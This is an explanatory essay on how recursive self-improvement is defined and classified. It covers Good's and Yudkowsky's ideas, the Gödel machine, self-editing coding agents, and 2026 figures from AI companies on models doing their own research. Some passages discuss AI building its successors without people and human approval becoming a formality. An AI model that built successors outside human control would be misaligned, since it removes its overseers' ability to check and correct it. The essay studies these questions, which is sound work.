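# Recursive self-improvement: what counts, and how to classify gains that pass between AI systems

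## What the term has meant and why its boundary is disputed

Recursive self-improvement, usually shortened to RSI, is the idea that AI can help make better AI, which can then help even more. The idea dates from the late 1950s, and for most of the time since, it was speculation about machines that nobody knew how to build. In 2026 the largest AI companies use the term for work in their own labs, but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

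Much of the disagreement is over whether AI has improved itself when one AI system makes another better. Suppose a model writes faster code for training the model that will replace it. People who agree on every fact about this case can still disagree about whether AI improved itself, because they take "self" to mean different things. The answer is no if "self" means that particular model, which is no more capable than it was before writing the code, and yes if it means the company's whole line of models.

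### What there is to improve

An AI system has several parts, and people or other AI systems can change each of them separately. The model consists mostly of its weights, which are numbers set during training and usually fixed afterwards. Training code is the programs that do the training, including the low-level routines that run on the chips. Training data is what those programs feed to the model, such as text, worked solutions, or problems with some way to score the answer. The finished model runs inside a harness, which some writers call a scaffold. The harness includes the prompts, tools, memory and control code that turn a model into an agent, meaning a system that can carry out a task over many steps. The system also depends on chips and the compute (the amount of calculation) they supply.

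How a gain passes between AI systems depends on which part changes. A harness edit takes effect the next time the agent runs, and since a harness is ordinary text and code, anyone who has a copy can try it with a different model. Better training code takes effect in the next training run and leaves existing models unchanged. Training data can come from people, from a model's own earlier answers, or from another model. Researchers use the term "distillation" for training one model on another's outputs.

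Gains from added compute are hard to classify. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, points out that almost any system will perform better with more memory or a faster processor. He doesn't count buying them as recursive improvement, because the system gets no better at improving itself. To qualify, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

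Whichever part changes, the work repeats four steps: propose a change, test it, keep it if it helps, and use the improved version in the next round. For example, an agent that fixes software bugs might propose adding a rule to its own instructions to rerun the failing test before submitting a fix. It tries the rule on a hundred old bugs, keeps the rule if it now fixes more of them, and then looks for the next change with the rule in place. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* (June 2026) describes the same loop at the scale of a company, where AI generates research ideas, tests them, and uses what it learns to build its successor.

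The word "recursive" refers to reuse, in which each round's output becomes the next round's input. Reuse alone does not guarantee continued gains. Yampolskiy gives the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them faster, which someone then runs on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more passes it would stop improving.

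The improver is the system that makes a change, and the recipient is the system whose performance the change raises. In the bug-fixing example, they are the same system. The dispute over RSI is mostly about how to classify cases where they are different systems.

### From Good's machine to seed AI

The British mathematician Irving John Good had the core idea by 1959, when he wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that a machine that is good enough "can be put to work designing an even better machine". The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself.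 Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Good's machine designs other machines, and nothing in the argument requires it to alter itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, instead described an AI that modifies itself, and *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) credits Yudkowsky with popularising the term "self-improvement". In September 1998, Yudkowsky's *Coding A Transhuman AI* announced a long, half-finished manuscript whose alternative titles included "The Art of Seed AIs". The notice for a new version in 2000, *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, explained a seed AI as one that can understand and rewrite its own source code. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defined it as an AI designed for "self-understanding,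 self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

In that 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky expected self-improvement to develop gradually. A young AI would first work on small parts of itself, using clear performance measures supplied by its programmers. What he called "true" recursive self-improvement would appear only later, once the AI had considerable general intelligence and understood its own design. So from the start, the phrase had a partial sense, which covered this early stage, as well as a full one.

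Yudkowsky's and Good's pictures both had other supporters. Yampolskiy quotes the computer scientist Marvin Minsky on a machine that "improves both itself and its model of itself", which matches Yudkowsky's picture. He also quotes the mathematician John von Neumann on automata that produce other automata more complex than themselves, which matches Good's. People have used the same name for both pictures ever since.

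Attempts to fix the boundary began fairly early. In a June 2008 mailing-list post, *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a working model of the process and ruled out two kinds of candidate: programs that change at random and are selected by an outside test they did not choose, and agents that receive outside information on how to improve. These conditions are demanding enough that Yudkowsky's young seed AI, with its programmer-supplied measures, would have trouble meeting them, as would the bug-fixing agent if a person picked the hundred bugs.

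Yampolskiy questioned what "self" still refers to once a system has rewritten itself so many times that most of its original code is gone. He suggested, perhaps not entirely seriously, that RSI could instead stand for "Recursive Source-code Improvement", and he described such a system as trying to create a different system that is better at the same goals. He also distinguished direct RSI, in which the system makes all the modifications itself, from an indirect kind, in which people and AI, or several AI systems, make them together. His treatment of the indirect kind is inconsistent. He writes that with unenhanced human scientists in the loop "we can't really talk about self-improvement", but in the next sentence he classes the arrangement as a type of RSI.

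### One term among many

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham (2026) quotes definitions from 28 publications, ranging from Good's 1965 paper to one from June 2026, the month he compiled them. He finds that most of the terms appear only once. A few became shared vocabulary, including "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "recursive self-improvement".

The entries define different kinds of things. Some describe a system. In 2007, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described a self-improving AI as one that understands its own behaviour and can change itself to do better. Others describe how much human work AI can take over. Holden Karnofsky's 2021 term PASTA covers AI, whether one system or a collection, that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden set the threshold at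 AI that could replace each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally capable AI systems that think at 30 times human speed. A third group, mostly by economists, defines an economic outcome without specifying how AI brings it about. William Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year, and Davidson in 2021 used "explosive growth" for growth above 30% a year.

Writers who use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" mean different things by it. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for an early AI that designs an improved version of itself, which then does the same. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for the AI company Anthropic, used it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor "fully autonomously". That same month, Clark, a co-founder of the company, distinguished two versions in his newsletter. His "maximalist" version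 is an AI smart enough to design its successor on its own. His "prosaic" version is "a compounding speedup of the productivity of the AI labs themselves", which doesn't require removing people from the work.

### What companies mean by it now

In September 2026, an Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, found that leading AI companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Some count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others count only AI doing that work fully autonomously.

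These readings differ widely. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the AP that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, because developers use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios article from the same week, described RSI as a model's ability to build better versions of itself "without human guidance", and treated it as a threshold that companies were getting close to. OpenAI, as quoted in Mint's *AI could become 'a danger to people'*, wrote that "fully autonomous RSI is not happening today". That can be true even if Thickstun is right, because the process he described still involves developers.

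OpenAI writes of "fully autonomous RSI", "rapid RSI" and "aligned, full RSI". The phrase "fully autonomous" would be redundant if RSI already meant full autonomy, so OpenAI seems to have in mind a broader process that comes in degrees. Favaro and Clark build full autonomy into the term. This difference affects how to classify Anthropic's own figures. The company said in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt while people supervise. Under the broader meaning, this is RSI and the figure measures its extent, whereas under Favaro and Clark's definition the figure measures progress towards RSI, which hasn't happened yet.

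Elon Musk's usage doesn't clearly match either side's. He said in March that at xAI, his AI company, "every successive model is built by the one before it", and added that people were still involved, though less and less.

The term is also vague for commercial and political reasons. In August the South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, in *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, reported that companies promoting their technology and people warning about its speed were both using the term RSI to suit themselves. Critics said the industry fails to distinguish current systems, which improve towards goals and tests that people have set, from AI that decides for itself what to improve. Mahoney made roughly this distinction in 2008.

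The same article has an example that shows why the improver and the recipient need separate names. OpenAI said it had used GPT-5.6 Sol, its frontier model at the time, to help post-train Luna, a lower-tier model. (Post-training shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text.) People took part, but Sol did some of the work of a training engineer. Sol was the improver and Luna the recipient. Luna isn't Sol's successor, and helping to train it did not by itself make Sol any better. Whether this was AI improving itself depends on what counts as the "self", a question Salvaggio raised in November about the whole debate.

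### Five cases and four definitions

Real examples like this one tend to mix several kinds of change. Five simpler cases pull them apart.

1. An agent edits its own harness while its weights stay fixed. It might rewrite its instructions or give itself a new tool. The improver and the recipient are the same agent, though the model inside it is, number for number, the one that was there before.
2. A stronger model edits a weaker model's harness. The weaker model does better at its tasks. The stronger model gets nothing out of it directly.
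3. A model speeds up the code that trains its successor at the same company. When the model makes the change, the recipient doesn't exist yet. The successor will be more capable only if the company puts the saved time and compute into further training or experiments.
4. Someone takes a harness developed with one company's model and runs it with another company's. The company whose model helped to develop the harness may not even know about it.
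5. A company trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. This is distillation across company lines. The recipient's weights change, and the model that supplied the outputs may have done nothing more than answer questions.

Case 1 is the only one in which a system changes itself in the ordinary sense. In case 3 the gain stays within a lineage, a sequence of versions each built from the previous one or with its help. In cases 4 and 5 the gain passes to a competitor.

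Most uses of the term rest on one of four definitions, or on a blend of them:

- On the strict definition, RSI happens when a system makes a lasting change to itself that makes it better at producing further improvements.
- On the successor definition, it happens when an AI system designs and builds the next AI system without people.
- On the process definition, the thing that improves is the whole research effort, people included, and RSI happens when AI in that effort helps make better AI that then rejoins it.
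- On the acceleration definition, RSI happens when AI progress speeds up although outside inputs, such as human labour and training compute, stay the same.

Yudkowsky's 2002 wording is closest to the strict definition, and Favaro and Clark's matches the successor definition almost word for word. Thickstun has the process definition in mind. Clark's "prosaic" version is harder to assign. It describes a speedup in the productivity of AI labs, which fits the process definition, but the word "compounding" suggests progress that feeds on itself, which the acceleration definition requires.

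## The strict definition: a system improves its own ability to improve

The strict definition sets three conditions for a change to count as RSI. The change has to persist after the task that prompted it, and it has to apply to the system that made it. It also has to be a meta-level change, meaning it alters the procedure that produces later improvements and doesn't just improve performance on tasks.

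The bug-fixing agent's rule about rerunning the failing test persists and benefits the agent that wrote it, but it only changes how the agent fixes bugs. The agent will look for its next change the same way it looked for this one. If the agent instead rewrites the instructions it follows when looking for changes, so that it sorts its old failures by cause before proposing anything, it will use the new method to find every later change. That makes the rewrite a meta-level change, even if the agent fixes no more bugs that day than the day before.

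### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky explained why he cared about this difference in a series of blog posts in 2008. In one of them, *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he imagined giving an AI two programming jobs. The first is to write a chess program, which the AI does using what it already knows, without changing itself. The second is to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI stores its own memories with an algorithm of this kind, so it can install the better one. It then uses the new algorithm in all its work, including the search for further improvements.

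Human progress mostly lacks that last step. People have accumulated knowledge for tens of thousands of years and used science to improve how they acquire it, but the human brain has hardly changed. It evolved by natural selection, and people haven't used their discoveries to redesign it.

Suppose a system with a fixed procedure gains 2 points on a test in each round, for a total of 20 after ten rounds. If every round also makes the procedure 10% more productive, the total is about 32, with 4.7 points coming from the tenth round. But if each round yields half as much as the one before, the total will never exceed 4. Yudkowsky concluded that recursive self-improvement "should either flatline or blow up", because steady growth would need diminishing returns of just the right strength. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated him at the time, expected improvements to accumulate gradually. Neither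 had measured rates of return, and one can accept the strict definition without taking a side.

Yudkowsky also didn't think self-editing was sufficient for takeoff. His example was EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It worked by rules of thumb and could modify them, including the ones it used for modifying rules. It still stalled, because its improvements didn't lead to enough further improvements. EURISKO made meta-level changes without understanding what they were for, so it fell short of what *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* had called "true" recursive self-improvement.

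### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, the purest example of the strict definition. It is a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is worth making.

1. The machine starts with a program that acts in the world and collects rewards, alongside a second program that searches for proofs.
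2. Its designer supplies axioms, which are formal statements describing the machine's hardware, its own code, what it may assume about its environment, and its utility. Utility here is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.
3. The proof searcher works systematically through possible proofs. It is looking for a proof of one particular kind of statement about some candidate rewrite: *expected utility if the machine switches now > expected utility if it keeps its current code and goes on searching*.
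4. When it finds such a proof, the machine installs the rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of that inequality represents continuing to search, which might turn up an even better rewrite later. A proof of the inequality therefore establishes that waiting isn't the better choice. It also removes the need for a higher-level program to check whether the machine is choosing its rewrites well, and for another program to check that one. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe this in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* as all the higher levels collapsing into a single layer.

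A Gödel machine can rewrite any part of its own software, so a single rewrite can meet all the conditions of the strict definition. But nobody runs a Gödel machine for practical work. The proofs need an exact formal description of the environment, and most real tasks don't have one. For example, no known theorem establishes whether rerunning a failing test will help a coding agent fix more bugs. Some good rewrites may also be unprovable from the machine's axioms, so it would never make them. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general method can decide whether a given modification is an improvement. They find that the people who build working systems have given up on proof and test their changes on benchmarks instead.

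Testing takes few resources, but somebody has to choose the tests and decide what happens to a version that passes. In most systems, the choice of tests and the rule for handling versions that pass stay fixed.

### Two systems that edit their own code

The Self-Taught Optimizer, or STOP, which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a short program called the improver. The improver takes a program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one that scores highest. The researchers then give the improver its own source code to improve, scoring each new version by how well it improves other programs.

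STOP aims directly at the ability to improve, while the language model's weights stay fixed. According to *Dalek* (2026), a paper on the design of agents, mean performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 and fell with a weaker model. The same procedure could therefore help or hurt depending on the language model, the one component it couldn't change. Zelikman and colleagues wrote that STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model itself is never altered.

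The better-known example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues published in 2025. It starts with a single coding agent, made of a language model with fixed weights and a harness of ordinary code, and builds an archive of variants. In each round, an outer program picks a parent from the archive, taking into account how well each agent performs and how many descendants it already has. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parent then edits its own code, guided by a diagnosis, to produce a child, and how an evaluation determines whether the child enters the archive. Any archived agent can become a parent later, so the versions form a branching tree. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, rose from 20% to 50%.

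Whether this satisfies the strict definition depends on what one counts as the improvement procedure. The edits persist, and they stay in the lineage of the agent that made them. The benchmark measures bug-fixing, but the agent uses the same coding skill to edit its own harness, so an agent that codes better should also be better at editing itself. The developers made this argument and had some evidence for it, since a version in which the agent writing the edits never changed gained less. However, as they acknowledged, the weights and the outer program that chose the parents stayed fixed throughout. They claimed that the system improves its ability to modify its own code, and presented it as a step towards self-improving AI. Sakana AI, which took part in the work, uses similar language in *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, calling its output of the past two years "practical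 milestones".

The developers' argument holds because self-editing is itself a coding task. If an agent got better at diagnosing diseases, we would have no reason to expect it to get better at rewriting its harness. Hyperagents, a 2026 follow-up, combines the agent that does the tasks and the agent that proposes changes into one editable program, so the system can directly edit how it modifies itself, whatever its tasks are.

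### How researchers now apply the test

Many papers published in 2026 try to define when self-improvement becomes recursive. In *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) distinguish three forms of self-improvement. In local improvement, a system revises its behaviour during one episode and retains nothing. In persistent adaptation, it carries the change into later work. In recursive development, it modifies the procedures that generate, evaluate or admit future updates. Gong, Bi and colleagues think many current systems achieve persistent adaptation without necessarily modifying those procedures.

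Requiring an improvement to persist rules out many gains from extra computation. A model often gets better results when it reasons for longer, or samples many answers and picks the best, but *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that this typically leaves no lasting change.

For the meta-level condition, the clearest formulation I know of in this literature comes from robotics.

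 Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, divide a system into a learner, *x*, which is what it can do, and an improver, *φ*, which is how it gets better. With *D* for the experience available in round *t*, their two update rules are, in slightly simplified notation:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*φ*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

*φ*ₜ₊₁ = *R*(*φ*ₜ, *x*ₜ, *D*ₜ)

The first rule uses the current improver to update the learner, and the second uses experience to revise the improver. In ordinary learning *φ* never changes. Recursion happens when the first rule uses the revised *φ* for later updates. A robot that adjusts its grip after dropping things has changed *x*. It changes *φ* if it detects that it has little experience of objects slipping and permanently changes how it picks its practice attempts.

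Han and colleagues don't require the revision operation *R* itself to change. If a system rewrites the code that defines its training rewards and trains its next version with the new code, they count that as recursion within a component, even though the program that wrote the code stays the same. On this view, the Darwin Gödel Machine's fixed outer program wouldn't disqualify it. I think something like this concession is unavoidable, since every system except the Gödel machine leaves some of its software fixed.

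A changed procedure may be no better than the old one, or may be worse. Han and colleagues therefore rank "inherited process revision" as a lower level of evidence than "verified improver gain", which requires the new improver to produce larger gains than the old one from the same starting point and with the same resources. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) adds a harder test, in which an improver that has learned from earlier repairs revises itself and must then outperform both its previous version and a version revised without that knowledge.

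Few studies provide this kind of evidence. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews 90 studies that describe their own systems as RSI. Of the 26 that claimed a better improvement procedure, 23 reported some related comparison, but only 4 compared an earlier and a later procedure from identical starting points on a matched budget. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) finds no robotics work that meets its full definition, which requires each updated procedure to outperform the one before it across tasks.

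### The five levels of Duan and colleagues

The most widely reported scale is in *The Last AI Built by Humans*, which Duan and colleagues posted on 10 September 2026. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* covers the same paper. The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) gives the levels as follows:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out upgrades that people designed |
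| 2 | Diagnoses its own weak spots and decides how to fix them |
| 3 | Decides what the model learns next |
| 4 | Decides how the model adapts after deployment |
| 5 | Redesigns the improvement process itself |

Only Level 5 corresponds to the strict definition. Duan and colleagues sorted 491 papers and placed 75.4% of them at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Zhang and colleagues, however, use a scale from Yampolskiy whose top level also means improving the capacity to improve, and they find that no deployed system has convincingly reached it. Much of the discrepancy is probably because Duan and colleagues graded research papers, while Zhang and colleagues graded deployed systems. A paper can describe a system that redesigns its improvement process without showing that the redesign keeps producing gains, and Duan and colleagues also consider sustained gains across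 model generations an open problem.

Some researchers use the name RSI but place their own work lower on the scale. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, Bai, Bai and colleagues (2026) had a language model write robot skills, test them in simulation and repair them. In all eight controlled campaigns, a repair session that started from the previous version produced a better skill than a rewrite from scratch, but the margin fell to five to three against the best of several attempts. The model's weights, prompts, tools and way of diagnosing faults never changed. Bai and colleagues call this "Skill-RSI" but claim only the first three of Duan's levels and leave improvement of the improver to future work.

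### Does the definition exclude how AI is built?

The argument for the strict definition is that it separates compounding improvement from other retained gains. The robot skills improved because each version built on the last, but nothing in the process made the tenth repair session more productive than the first. If any retained gain counted as RSI, the term would cover this process and most of machine learning, and we would need another term for Yudkowsky's question of whether improvement increases the ability to improve.

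The objection is that a trained model seldom edits itself. Training sets its weights, and the next model is a separate system. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* recounts that coding agents can now write and edit entire files, and some of that code goes into building later models. But when a model speeds up the code that trains its successor (case 3), the model itself does not improve. If "self" means that one model, the strict definition excludes both Good's ultraintelligent machine and what is probably the main way AI now contributes to better AI.

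Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, would require even more. He told Live Science that a system can't recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This seems to me to work better as a prediction than as a definition. A loop confined to the harness could be recursive and still stop improving because of the parts it can't change, as STOP did with weaker models.

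The best reply to the main objection is that successors can inherit the improved procedure. Zhou and colleagues define a robot's generation as everything it retains after a round: its weights, harness, improvement procedure and stored experience. A training server, or a language-model agent that edits code, belongs to the system if the improvement procedure calls on it and it writes into that retained state. The lineage is then the system that improves itself. In case 3, the faster training code persists, stays in the lineage and changes how the company produces the next model, so it meets all the conditions. The company would still have to measure whether it is a better procedure.

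Cases 4 and 5 still fall outside the definition because the gain goes to another company's lineage. Case 2, in which a stronger model edits a weaker one's harness, also falls outside unless there is a return path, a route by which the gain later helps the stronger model or its successors. A return path doesn't exist just because a harness works well with a different model.

I find this reply convincing, but it makes the definition much easier to satisfy. Once models do a large share of AI research, a model that is better at research is also a better part of the procedure that builds the next one, and the distinction between learner and improver starts to disappear. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper makes the same argument about coding. The reply also brings the strict definition close to the successor definition. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) states that definition as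 an AI creating a better AI, which creates a better one in turn, with no separate condition about the method.

If the lineage includes training servers and coding agents, it isn't obvious why it should exclude the engineers who work alongside them. Zhou and colleagues exclude them with a rule that no human may write into the weights, the harness or the improvement procedure. Even at Level 5, Duan and colleagues let people set the objectives, protect the tests and veto releases. At an AI company today, engineers and models both write the training code, so case 3 would fail Zhou and colleagues' rule however much the model contributed.

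## The successor definition: AI builds the next AI without people

Under the successor definition, RSI happens when an AI designs and develops the next AI on its own, by any method. The main requirement is that people are not involved, which is one condition among several for Zhou and colleagues. A model that built a better model by following its developers' old recipe step by step would qualify. It would fail the strict definition, because the procedure for making improvements would be the same as before.

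### From Bostrom to Conitzer

Published versions of this definition differ in what they require. In the passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) that Cunningham quotes, Bostrom doesn't say that the AI must work alone. Favaro and Clark, in their article for Anthropic, require full autonomy, but they define a capability, so a single AI that could build its successor would meet their definition. The computer scientist Conitzer describes a chain of AIs, each building a better one.

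Favaro and Clark's sentence also leaves out the word "better", though they surely intend it. The word is needed because an AI can build a weaker AI almost unaided, as Conitzer found in an informal experiment. As an ordinary user, he asked an AI to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from one prompt with no technical guidance, and when he asked for improvements, it tried several, apparently with some success. The new model was still far weaker than the AI that trained it, partly because an ordinary user gets very little compute.

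Clark has used other names for the same threshold. In *Import AI 455*, a May issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) called it "no-human-involved AI R&D" and gave it a probability of at least 60% by the end of 2028. In *Import AI 460*, a June issue, Clark (2026) called it the "maximalist" version of RSI and wrote that the "prosaic" version, a compounding speedup at AI labs, had already started at Anthropic. Days earlier, in their article, he and Favaro had written of RSI that "we are not there yet". Both statements are based on the same company data, and they are compatible only because the article uses "RSI" to mean just the maximalist version.

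Clark called the evidence for the prosaic version suggestive but not conclusive. He hadn't seen AI produce the rare ideas that change the field's direction, but he doubts that the maximalist version needs them. He argued in May that most progress comes from scaling a system up, finding out what breaks and fixing it, so an uncreative AI could probably still build its successors, only more slowly. He expected the first demonstration to involve a small model, since frontier models cost far more and take many people to build.

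### What makes a model the successor of another

A successor is a separate model with its own weights, so something other than the weights has to connect it to the old model. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Anthropic imagines that "each new version of Claude could be built by the version before it". Claude is the name of a product line, and its versions are connected by lineage, because each helped to produce the next, and by ownership, because one company owns them all.

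An AI and its successor don't need to have similar designs. Today's frontier models use an architecture called the Transformer, and Favaro and Clark think that further progress might require replacing it. If Claude invented a replacement and used it to train a new model, the two models would share neither weights nor architecture. It would be odd to disqualify Claude for that, since inventing the architecture would be the most impressive part of the work.

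A case is harder to classify if one company's model designs and trains a competitor's next model without help from people. Conitzer's wording covers this case because an AI has created a better AI, and the new model descends from the one that built it. But the company whose model did the work still has only its old model, so the case wouldn't count if the successor had to belong to the same company. Whether ownership should matter depends on the purpose of the classification. It matters for forecasting which company will pull ahead, but has little bearing on concerns about AI development escaping human control.

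The definition therefore combines two separate questions: who does the work, and whose system improves. PostTrainBench, a benchmark that Clark discusses in the May issue, tests only the first. It gives an AI agent a small open model, such as one from the Qwen or Gemma families, and has the agent train it to do better on a particular test. No person does the training, but the model that improves isn't the agent's successor. As of April, the best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for the versions that human developers had tuned. At Anthropic, Claude does help build its own successor, but people do part of the work.

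### How much human help is too much

In October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group on the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with RSI. The participants soon found that they needed a clearer definition of RSI. It was unclear whether a process would count if people still did some of the steps, or if the AI did everything but people had to supply the hardware or approve each proposal. Conitzer suspects that approval could become a formality. He compares it to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. The judge has the authority to overrule the label but may never do so.

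In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (Planned Obsolescence, April 2026), Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, grades human involvement in a field by how much output would fall if people stopped working in it, and how much it would fall if AI stopped instead. She names three milestones. The table uses invented figures for a lab whose people and AI together make 100 units of progress a year.

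| Milestone | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | AI alone makes at least some progress | AI alone makes 5 |
| Parity | Losing the AI costs more than losing the people | AI alone makes 40, people alone make 30 |
| Supremacy | Progress speeds up when people leave | AI alone makes 110 |

In the parity example, removing the AI takes away 70 units and removing the people takes away 60. The two losses add up to more than 100 because people and AI make each other more productive. Cotra's own example is farming. Giving up machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, but farming hasn't reached adequacy because the machines produce nothing without people.

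The successor definition, read literally, requires only adequacy. An AI workforce that made 5 units a year could still build a better model eventually. But Favaro and Clark also describe a future in which the availability of compute, or the speed of finding more efficient methods, sets the pace of AI development. That requires AI development to hardly slow down when people leave. Cotra had earlier defined "full automation of AI R&D" in roughly this sense, as the point where the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% arbitrary and places this threshold somewhat beyond parity.

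In April, Cotra thought AI research probably hadn't reached adequacy. She expected that if agents had to continue without people, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She wasn't certain, and noted that the moment AI reached adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand its research to AI that could barely do it. She guessed that adequacy would come within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year.

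Her other three milestones apply the same conditions to AI production, meaning chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI systems. This gives a more precise answer to the working group's question about hardware. An AI that does all the research while people build its data centres could have reached supremacy in AI research but not adequacy in AI production.

### What the companies have measured

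Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. This figure covers lines that entered production code. Company leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The 80% figure is somewhat conservative because the company can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. People still direct and review much of the work.

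AI can write a large share of a company's code without speeding up its research by a similar amount. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company said AI assistance had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, helps explain the gap. It says that the parts of a process that don't get faster limit how much the whole can speed up. If coding took half of a team's time and became eight times as fast, the team would work only about 1.8 times as fast overall. At Anthropic, human review of the extra code has become one such bottleneck.

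The company's index of work that Claude "leads" covers research as well as engineering. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. On more than 90% of the work, Claude could at least do large parts of a task under close human direction. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch had listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI could automate each one, as a first attempt that it expected others to correct.

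Anthropic rated itself on the scale using Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the field has no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks.

The successor definition requires the top level, at which an AI would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without people. Claude hasn't reached that level in any area Anthropic measured. Even if the 26% rose to 100%, the definition would not apply, because people would still be supervising all of the work.

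OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said in September that the company had met a target, set in 2025, of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

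OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would also work under human supervision, so the company could meet it without meeting the successor definition.

Both companies still rely on people most for choosing goals, and Anthropic has tested one part of that work. It had Claude models suggest a next step at 129 points in real research sessions where the researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, judged the suggestions. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, beat it 64% of the time. However, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time at 127 points where the researcher had chosen well. The models are getting better at finding a way out of a mistake, but this is still far from being able to run the research.

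### Why a share of the work is not a gain in the model

None of these figures measures how much AI's work improved the next model. That would require knowing how good the model would have been without that work. Companies also add compute, data and staff from one model to the next, and any of these could account for the improvement. OpenAI reports that its researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August, but adds that its available compute had also grown significantly.

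AI also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of API errors (failures when other software calls the company's models) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Fixes like these raise the share of code that Claude writes, but they don't necessarily make the next Claude more capable.

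Staff surveys address the missing comparison by having people estimate what they would have produced without AI. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February risk report, found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people are bad at estimating such effects. Even a perfect survey would measure how much staff produce, which is only an indirect measure of how capable the next model is.

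Better data might not settle the matter either. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that experts disagree about whether automation will speed up AI progress because they start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Two people can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same 26%.

### Is full autonomy the right place for the line?

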